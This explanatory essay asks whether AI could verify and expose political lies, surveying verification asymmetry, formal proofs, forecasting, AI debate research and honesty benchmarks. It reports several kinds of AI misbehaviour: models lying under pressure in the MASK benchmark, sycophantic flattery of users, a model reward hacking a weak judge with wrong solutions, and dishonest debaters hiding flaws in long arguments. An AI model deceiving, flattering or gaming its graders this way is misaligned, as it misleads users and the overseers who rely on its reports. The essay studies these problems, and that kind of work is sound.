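Some arithmetic problems are far harder to solve than to check. In 2020, researchers found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two primes and confirm the answer in a fraction of a second, and its owner doesn't have to trust the researchers or know how they did it.

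In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples of the same gap, such as sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check. He also describes tasks that take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Finding out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people takes years, though proposing it takes a moment.

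Wei cites Brandolini's law, a popular saying that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it, but the LessWrong essay on secrecy assumed that checking a claim is usually much easier than fabricating a coherent false one. Both can be true, because a falsehood is easy to utter but may be hard to keep consistent with everything on record. An AI that refuted falsehoods easily would remove much of the liar's advantage, provided that people could then check the refutation.

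If an AI searches a million emails and finds one in which a minister arranged to meet a donor, people can easily check the finding by reading that email, although they would also need to know that it was genuine. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives, when checking becomes easy. A causal claim about a past policy may never become easy to check. If an AI concludes that extra police did not cause a fall in burglary, a doubter has to examine which towns it compared and whether other reasonable comparisons give a different answer. That could take a statistician nearly as long as the original analysis.

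Confirming that a record exists is also much easier than confirming that none does. If the AI reports that no document supports the minister's figure, a reader would have to repeat the whole search to be sure, though the minister could refute the verdict by producing one document. The same problem affects a case built from weak traces. A reader could confirm all ten traces the AI reported and still be misled, because the list would leave out the forty others that the AI looked for and did not find.

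Economists similarly distinguish information by whether a court can establish it. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* notes that people can buy insurance against rain but not against feeling discouraged. Unless a minister wrote down what he believed, his belief is hard to verify in the same way as discouragement, so it will usually be harder to confirm that he lied than that he was wrong.

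### What happened when OpenAI published 722 proofs

Mathematicians can make a long argument almost as easy to check as a multiplication by writing it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. They write the theorem and every step as code, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Writing a proof this way takes extra work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

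On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking and many of the proofs have Lean versions. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, and OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) found Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%.

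OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. The withdrawal rate is low, but it counts only the fatal errors that people had found within a day.

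Most of the checking had not yet been done. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found that only one had a formal verification (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

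Without such a proof, experts have to read the argument, and an AI can write arguments faster than they can read them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged this problem in February, when the company tried ten research-level problems set by mathematicians. One of the organisers, Mohammed Abouzaid, told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that the first round had shown how hard the results can be to check, partly because the models make mistakes no human expert would. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists tried to verify it.

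Lean can accept a proof of a true theorem even when the informal argument it was meant to translate is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it.

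Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the written paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. In another, the two reach different bounds by different arguments. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two separate proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

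A political claim would need translating too. A computer can compare the FBI's violent crime rates for different years, but it cannot confirm what Joe Biden meant by "near a record 50-year low". Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Their result is about the worst cases, and people agree on the meaning of most sentences. But politicians often choose their words to be ambiguous, so the hard cases will be more common in politics than in mathematics.

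A valid proof also leaves the claims made about it unchecked. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, it said that the problems had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised people to treat as unverified claims that a single AI agent solved a problem at the first attempt, until others can run the model. An AI's report on a politician could have the same weakness if it combined a figure that anyone can look up with remarks about his motives that nobody can test.

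### Why checkable tasks are easier to learn

Verifiability also affects how good an AI becomes. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explains that developers turn a language model into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries to solve problems instead of predicting what comes next in a text. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. If the answer is a number or code that has to run, developers can repeat this millions of times without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

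Wei turned this into what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the score closely tracks the answer's quality, and the score ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei predicted in 2025 that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. He offers limited evidence for the law, mainly that AI has done well on the popular benchmarks of the past decade, nearly all of which are easy to check.

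Judging whether politicians lie has almost none of these properties. Fact-checkers often disagree, checking one claim can take hours, and researchers rarely know for certain who lied.

Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems that people can check when they need the answer from problems that they cannot check then but that belong to the same family as others with known answers. For example, a developer could train an AI on thousands of old statistical claims that later evidence settled. The AI might then judge new claims well, but users could not check an individual verdict and would have to rely on the AI's record.

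An AI can learn to tell the truth even when some of the labels it is trained on are wrong. Suppose fact-checkers label claims true or false and are right 72% of the time. If their mistakes are random, the true answer earns a reward 72% of the time and the false one 28%, so the AI still does best by giving the true answer. With enough training, it could become more accurate than the fact-checkers. But if they all rely on the same miscounted burglary figure, the false answer earns the reward every time, and further training makes the AI repeat the mistake more consistently.

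Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article about tools that help people find out what is true, warns that when nobody has a good measure of success, developers who reward the answers people find helpful may get an AI that is persuasive rather than right. They could have another AI grade the answers, but they would then need to know that the grader's subtle errors were not compounding.

### Whether the skill carries over

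An AI could still become good at questions that nobody can grade by learning general habits of reasoning from questions that people can grade. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The model had to write complete proofs, which a program could not check against an answer key. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out that developers could not hire enough people to grade such proofs for training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI claimed that it had built a general reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for the Olympiad.

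If so, skill had spread from problems that are easy to grade to harder ones. But OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model, and the proofs were still in mathematics, where experts agree on what counts as correct. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked how far the result would transfer to other sciences, and political claims differ from mathematics even more than those sciences do.

Better reasoning has not always made models more truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI tested its reasoning model o3 on questions about people, and it invented answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. o3 also gave more correct answers, because it attempted more questions. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a developer can improve a model's performance on hard problems while making it more likely to guess.

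Reasoning at length barely helped models predict PolitiFact's ratings of political claims, which is also discouraging, although the models may have lacked evidence rather than skill. A better experiment would take one model before and after training on mathematics and code, give both versions the same complete evidence about old political claims, and score their verdicts against facts that emerged later.

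Some skills should transfer well. An AI that has learned to find a contradiction in a proof can probably find one in a budget, and searching an archive is much the same task whether the subject is chemistry or a minister's diary. It is less clear that mathematics would teach an AI how often ministers read their briefings. Wei expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. Public tests may not reveal where AI is weaker. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a set of unsolved problems chosen so that a computer can check any proposed solution, since grading written mathematics is laborious and error-prone. This is a sensible design, but a high score is weak evidence that an AI can answer questions no computer can check.

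### Forecasts that come due

Forecasting is closer to politics than mathematics is, and forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. Suppose a minister says that his plan has a 90% chance of shortening hospital waiting lists within two years, and an AI's estimate is 20%. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the lists don't get shorter, the AI scores 0.2², or 0.04, and the minister scores 0.9², or 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

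One result proves little, because events with a 20% chance happen fairly often. The AI gave the disappointing outcome an 80% chance and the minister gave it 10%, so the result favours the AI's estimate by a factor of 8. If the lists had shortened, the result would have favoured the minister's estimate by a factor of 4.5. After three independent disagreements with the same probabilities, all going the AI's way, the factor would be 512, which an observer could work out without knowing anything about hospitals.

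AI systems were already close to the best human forecasters in 2025. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, in which models and people forecast the same events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. In the summer of 2025, a system built by Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth among several hundred entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

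Forethought expects AI to improve forecasting tools, with no serious problem getting ground truth to check them against. It suggests training models only on text from before a chosen date, so researchers can immediately test them on what happened afterward. Very long-range forecasts remain hard to test, and a forecaster everyone trusted might change the outcome, for example by predicting a bank run.

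A forecast can show that a promise was unrealistic, but not that the minister knew it. If he loses the vote on his plan, the forecast may never be tested, because nobody will learn what the plan would have done. Voters may also have to decide before the two years are up.

### Making more claims checkable

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. For political claims, much of this work is keeping good records.

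Some cameras now sign their pictures. The camera computes a short code, called a hash, from the image file and signs it with a secret key stored inside the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the picture came from that camera and that nobody has altered it, because changing even one pixel changes the hash. This would help people decide whether a photograph of the minister with the donor is real.

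A camera's signature proves where a file came from, but not that the scene was what it seemed, because the camera will also sign a photograph of two actors or of a fake image on a screen. The device can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing system after a photographer found that one camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign an image from elsewhere. A missing signature doesn't prove much either while most cameras don't sign their pictures and many websites remove the signature information.

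Published data and code can help readers check an AI's verdict on a statistical claim. If the minister's department released the figures and the program behind its claim about burglary, an AI could rerun the calculation, try other definitions and show which choice changed the answer. Readers could then repeat that step. But this would reveal errors in the analysis more reliably than errors in the data. If police stations had failed to record some burglaries, everyone who ran the program would get the same wrong answer. Governments also cannot publish some records, such as medical files, without revealing private information.

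A dated prediction prevents people from pretending that they knew the outcome all along. A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction secret can publish its hash and reveal the text later, so that others can confirm the two match. But the forecaster can still hide failures. Someone who secretly registered all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions could later reveal only the one that was entirely right. Only a register of every prediction, including the wrong ones, would solve this. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland similarly demanded that the company publish the ones the model had failed to solve.

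Open archives preserve statements that people may later find inconvenient. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps copies of web pages that their owners have since changed or deleted, so an AI can cite an old promise and readers can see it for themselves. Separate copies held by different organizations make it harder for a government to rewrite the past. Archives can't supply conversations that nobody recorded, and an archived press release may still be false.

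With such records, an AI could attach to each verdict a list of its sources, its calculations and the searches that found nothing. A doubter would then need to check only the steps he disputed. In a long case he might not know which step was weak, so some researchers propose AI debate, in which a second AI looks for the weak step.

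## Whether the true side wins when AIs argue

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The procedure is meant to replace a question that people can't check with a smaller one that they can. For example, a voter can't redo the statistics on whether extra police cut burglary, but she may be able to settle whether one town hired its officers in March or October.

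*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, each trying to expose a weakness in what the other has said. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

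A debate follows a single line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare beaches or climates, because each system has already chosen the objection it rates most damaging. Their central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

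### How a debate corners a false claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a dispute over how many prime numbers lie below some large number, but it works equally well for a dispute over how many burglaries took place. Suppose the minister's AI claims that the country's 1,024 police stations recorded 200,000 burglaries last year, when their registers contain 210,000. Both AIs have read every register, but the judge has time to open only one.

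The judge asks the minister's AI for separate totals for stations 1 to 512 and stations 513 to 1,024. If both totals were right, they would add up to 210,000, so at least one must be wrong, and the opposing AI points to it. The minister's AI then has to split that half in two, and the opposing AI again picks a part with a false total. After ten splits, only one station is left. The minister's AI says the station's register lists 150 burglaries, the opposing AI says 190, and the judge counts the entries.

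The judge has added a few numbers and read one register instead of 1,024. If the minister's AI had told the truth, its opponent would have had to dispute a correct figure at every stage and would have lost when the judge opened the register.

Debate works only if the judge can see real evidence at the end. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate about what a minister told his adviser in private would fail for the same reason.

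### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H has to answer questions alone, it can handle a class of problems known as P. If someone supplies an answer and H only has to check it, it can handle the class NP, which contains many problems that seem much harder to solve than to check. In a debate, every statement can meet with a reply, so the side arguing for "yes" on a question q can force a win if

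∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a good answer to that reply, and so on until H accepts. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

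One such problem is who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly. An amateur can't tell by looking at the board, but can watch two champions play the game out and count the score.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, always finding the best available statement no matter how much computing that takes. Without this assumption, the more skilled debater may win while arguing the false side, just as a chess champion can beat a beginner from a losing position. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with human judges.

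"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing a few pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike debaters who argue in words, however, these programs could not falsify their evidence.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update*, which Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano published in 2020, describes experiments in which people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to evade their opponents, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the organisers could save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and let the opponent question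 that copy, which would not know how the debate had continued. Another new rule let debaters dispute whether a set of true statements supported the conclusion. An opponent could use this rule against a finance minister who announced a 4% pay rise but left out the 6% rise in prices.

Barnes and Christiano could not fix what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which nearly every step is right and nobody, including the debater, knows which step is wrong. For example, a mathematical test can prove that a huge number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can then pick some value X and argue that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. One of the two claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but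 Barnes and Christiano believe that someone could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they studied.

In politics, the long argument might be a statistical report which concludes that the minister's policy cut burglary, but has a mistake in one of its 1,000 steps. The opposing AI knows from better evidence that the conclusion is false, but can't find the mistake. If it checks 20 steps at random, it has a 2% chance of finding it. A sound report would always pass this check and this one would pass 98% of the time, so passing is very weak evidence that a report is sound (a likelihood ratio of about 1.02). Random checks work better on arguments that can survive some mistakes. If the conclusion would stand unless at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, checking 20 steps of a failed argument would uncover a mistake at least 88% of the time.

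Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is short enough to search or would still hold despite a few errors. They think many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of something because of long experience but be unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules under which an honest debater using a moderate amount of computation can beat an opponent using vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which loses much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

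Some of the same researchers suggested a different solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which gives the two systems different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the example of the huge number, the estimator could give each of the liar's two claims a probability of 50%. The liar doesn't know the factors either, so he can't reliably show that either estimate is wrong, and his argument fails.

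Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a correct argument needs all of its 100 steps to be true, and the estimator gives each step a 99% probability. If the steps are independent, the probability that they are all true is 37%, so the argument loses. If instead the argument is that ten separate records each refute a minister's denial, the same small doubt about each record hardly weakens it, because one genuine record is enough.

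These rules therefore reject some true claims to keep out false ones. An early version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and corrected before becoming co-authors.

### What judges gain from a debate

Experiments have tested two kinds of weak judge. Some judges lacked a text that the debaters could read, and others had the same material as the debaters but less ability or knowledge. The public is like the first kind when an AI argues from a million emails it has searched. The public may be like the second kind when an AI argues about what caused a fall in burglary, because the figures can be public and still confuse most people.

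Debate has worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about short stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, while the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they had no help.

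Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, again with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge who always believed the adviser would do no better than guessing. Advisers can also cause errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper on how people can verify an AI's answers, attributes many judges' errors in an earlier experiment to human advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting judges answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text the judges could not see, but the results were mixed when they did not.

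In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how well AI judges could assess a stronger model's solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles. The judges saw the whole problem along with the solution. In some trials, a second copy of the stronger model also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. This raised the judges' scores in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

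Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through it. In the two pairs where criticism didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and treated the criticism as something to summarise rather than test. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible, and a voter who reads an AI's criticism of a minister could also fail to check it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

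Debate helped people who lacked specialist knowledge less than it helped people who only lacked access to a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the subject, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns each of up to 100 words. Reading the debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser instead, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

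The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates alone, and 53 of them were right at the end. That is a real improvement on where they started but not clearly better than guessing. A verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of a minister. When the researchers combined several people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, 65.3% of the group verdicts were right. People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up just over a quarter of the judges.

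Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall might be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the judges were different models, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A panel of identical AIs may therefore reach agreement without getting closer to the truth.

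Debate is still mostly a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper on overseeing AI research, finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Much political persuasion lacks the protections of a debate. A campaign's chatbot can talk to a voter for ten minutes with no opponent to contradict it, and the voter doesn't have to decide whether it is right.

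In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue and rate their agreement with an opinion before and after. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the opinion the researchers had told the model to promote. The researchers then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, using AI that they had tested against professional fact-checkers.

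Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's values. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A listener therefore heard at least nine false claims instead of about two, along with more true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

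The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also had no added effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models seem to have become less accurate because they were producing so many claims. This is mildly reassuring because it means a persuader does not need to lie, but it also means that lying may not make a persuader less persuasive.

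A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with a conversation about something else.

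The number of checkable claims in a conversation again predicted how persuasive it was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. How much of what listeners heard was false had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). So an AI could mislead people about a minister, in either direction, without their noticing.

These experiments are limited evidence about lies. The models argued for policies, such as changes to taxation or immigration, rather than for statements the researchers knew to be true or false. Participants were paid, and few voters would discuss policy with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour. The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers could reach five to ten months later, only 1.9 points of an original 12.9-point shift remained. Nobody argued the other side, so the results do not show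 what would happen if a voter heard two equally persuasive AIs argue opposite sides.

### What gives the truth an advantage

In a 2017 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander called methods asymmetric weapons if they work better for people who are right, and symmetric if they work equally well for anyone. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric, because the side with more soldiers or better speakers wins whether or not it is right. He thought logical debate was asymmetric, because the side that is right can present stronger evidence. But LessWrong's *asymmetric weapons* quotes him limiting this claim to ideal conditions, where "everyone is charitable and intelligent and wise".

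Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a conversation full of factual claims, though it looks like logical debate, can help the false side almost as much as the true side when the listener can't check the claims. Earlier research they cite found that AI could talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

Lukas Finnveden, who studies how advanced AI could affect society, has argued for aiming to make AI better at conveying true beliefs than false ones. Researchers could measure progress by having the same AI argue for true statements with some people and for false ones with others, then taking the difference between how far it moved each group. If it moved the first group 12 points towards the truth and the second 12 points towards falsehood, the truth would have no advantage. A more persuasive model might move both groups further without changing that.

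Limiting how much each side can say may increase that difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A listener who receives 12 claims instead of 37 has a better chance of checking the important ones, though the experiment did not test whether people checked them.

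Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. This worked only with a word limit on the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit does exclude some sound objections that need more than 150 words.

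Debate's designers also assume that the two sides are equally capable, and experimenters usually achieve this by using copies of one model. In an election, one party might be able to afford a much better AI than its rivals, and could then win arguments whether or not its claims were true.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens when neither side can prove its case. Under the prover-estimator rules, the prover loses. If the minister has to prove that his policy cut burglary, a report too complicated to check will count against him. But if his critics have to prove that he lied about it, the same report will protect him, because they cannot show which step is false, let alone that he knew it was false.

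## Whether the AI would report what it finds

An AI could work out that a minister lied and still tell the public something else. It might have learned in training to give answers people like, or its owner might have told it to protect the minister. It might also have aims of its own, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In a debate between AIs, an opponent could point out what it had omitted, but most people who ask a chatbot about a politician hear from only one system.

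An AI can be honest without being truthful, or truthful without being honest. If it repeats a miscounted burglary figure that it trusts, it is honest but says something false. If it wrongly concludes that a correct figure is too low, but repeats the figure because its owner told it to, it says something true dishonestly, much as Sartre's Ibbieta did. Greater capability should make an AI's conclusions more accurate, but it doesn't determine whether the AI states them. A more capable system would also be better at predicting which false answer a listener would accept.

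### How training can favour the popular answer

A model that learns to predict human writing learns people's mistakes along with the facts. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. A model that imitates what people write may answer "seven years of bad luck". The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, because they were better at imitating the misconceptions.

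That trend has since reversed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, point out that even larger models score higher on TruthfulQA. But developers now also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can teach a model to flatter people.

Suppose burglary has fallen but 60% of raters believe it has risen, and every rater approves only of answers that match their own opinion. An AI that always says burglary fell would win approval from 40% of raters, and one that always says it rose would win approval from 60%. An AI that could guess each rater's opinion from the wording of the question, and agree with it, would win everyone's approval. In this case, a more perceptive AI would become less truthful, at least with the people who are wrong.

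In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it flattered users excessively and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models for the same tendency in a study released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer about half the time when shown Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

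People in Cheng's experiments rated flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the flattering model again, so a company competing for users has a reason to leave some flattery in. Her study mostly concerned personal disputes, which leave more room for kindness than a question about burglary figures does. But people may also hope for a particular answer to a factual question, such as whether their favourite politician lied.

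### Honesty under pressure

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when it has no incentive to lie. For example, they might ask three times, in neutral terms, for the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. For yes-or-no questions, they add two indirect questions to check consistency. Separately, they put the model in a situation where a false figure would be useful, such as writing a press statement for someone whom the true figure would embarrass. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. If the model gives the same wrong figure with and without pressure, it is inaccurate but honest.

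Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among ten models whose results they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models also evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The researchers don't count evasion as lying, but an AI that avoids saying whether a minister lied will not expose him.

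Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, was 0.87 between computation and accuracy and −0.60 between computation and honesty. Models trained with more computation generally knew more and lied more. This doesn't mean that size causes dishonesty, and Ren and colleagues think developers' design choices and later training probably explain the more honest models' scores. If so, developers can make models more honest, though simple attempts have had limited success. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* reports that telling models they must always be honest helped slightly and modifying their internal representations helped moderately, but neither stopped the lying.

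MASK's automatic scoring agreed with the researchers on 86.4% of the 150 examples they labeled by hand, so small differences between models mean little. MASK also does not penalize omissions, so a model that announced a 4% pay rise but left out a 6% rise in prices would pass.

A more basic objection is that a model which writes a false press statement on request resembles a ghostwriter more than a liar. This has some force, but a politician's staff would make exactly this kind of request. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of pressure in MASK, and in one, the developer's instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. A political party or company that runs its own chatbot could write such instructions.

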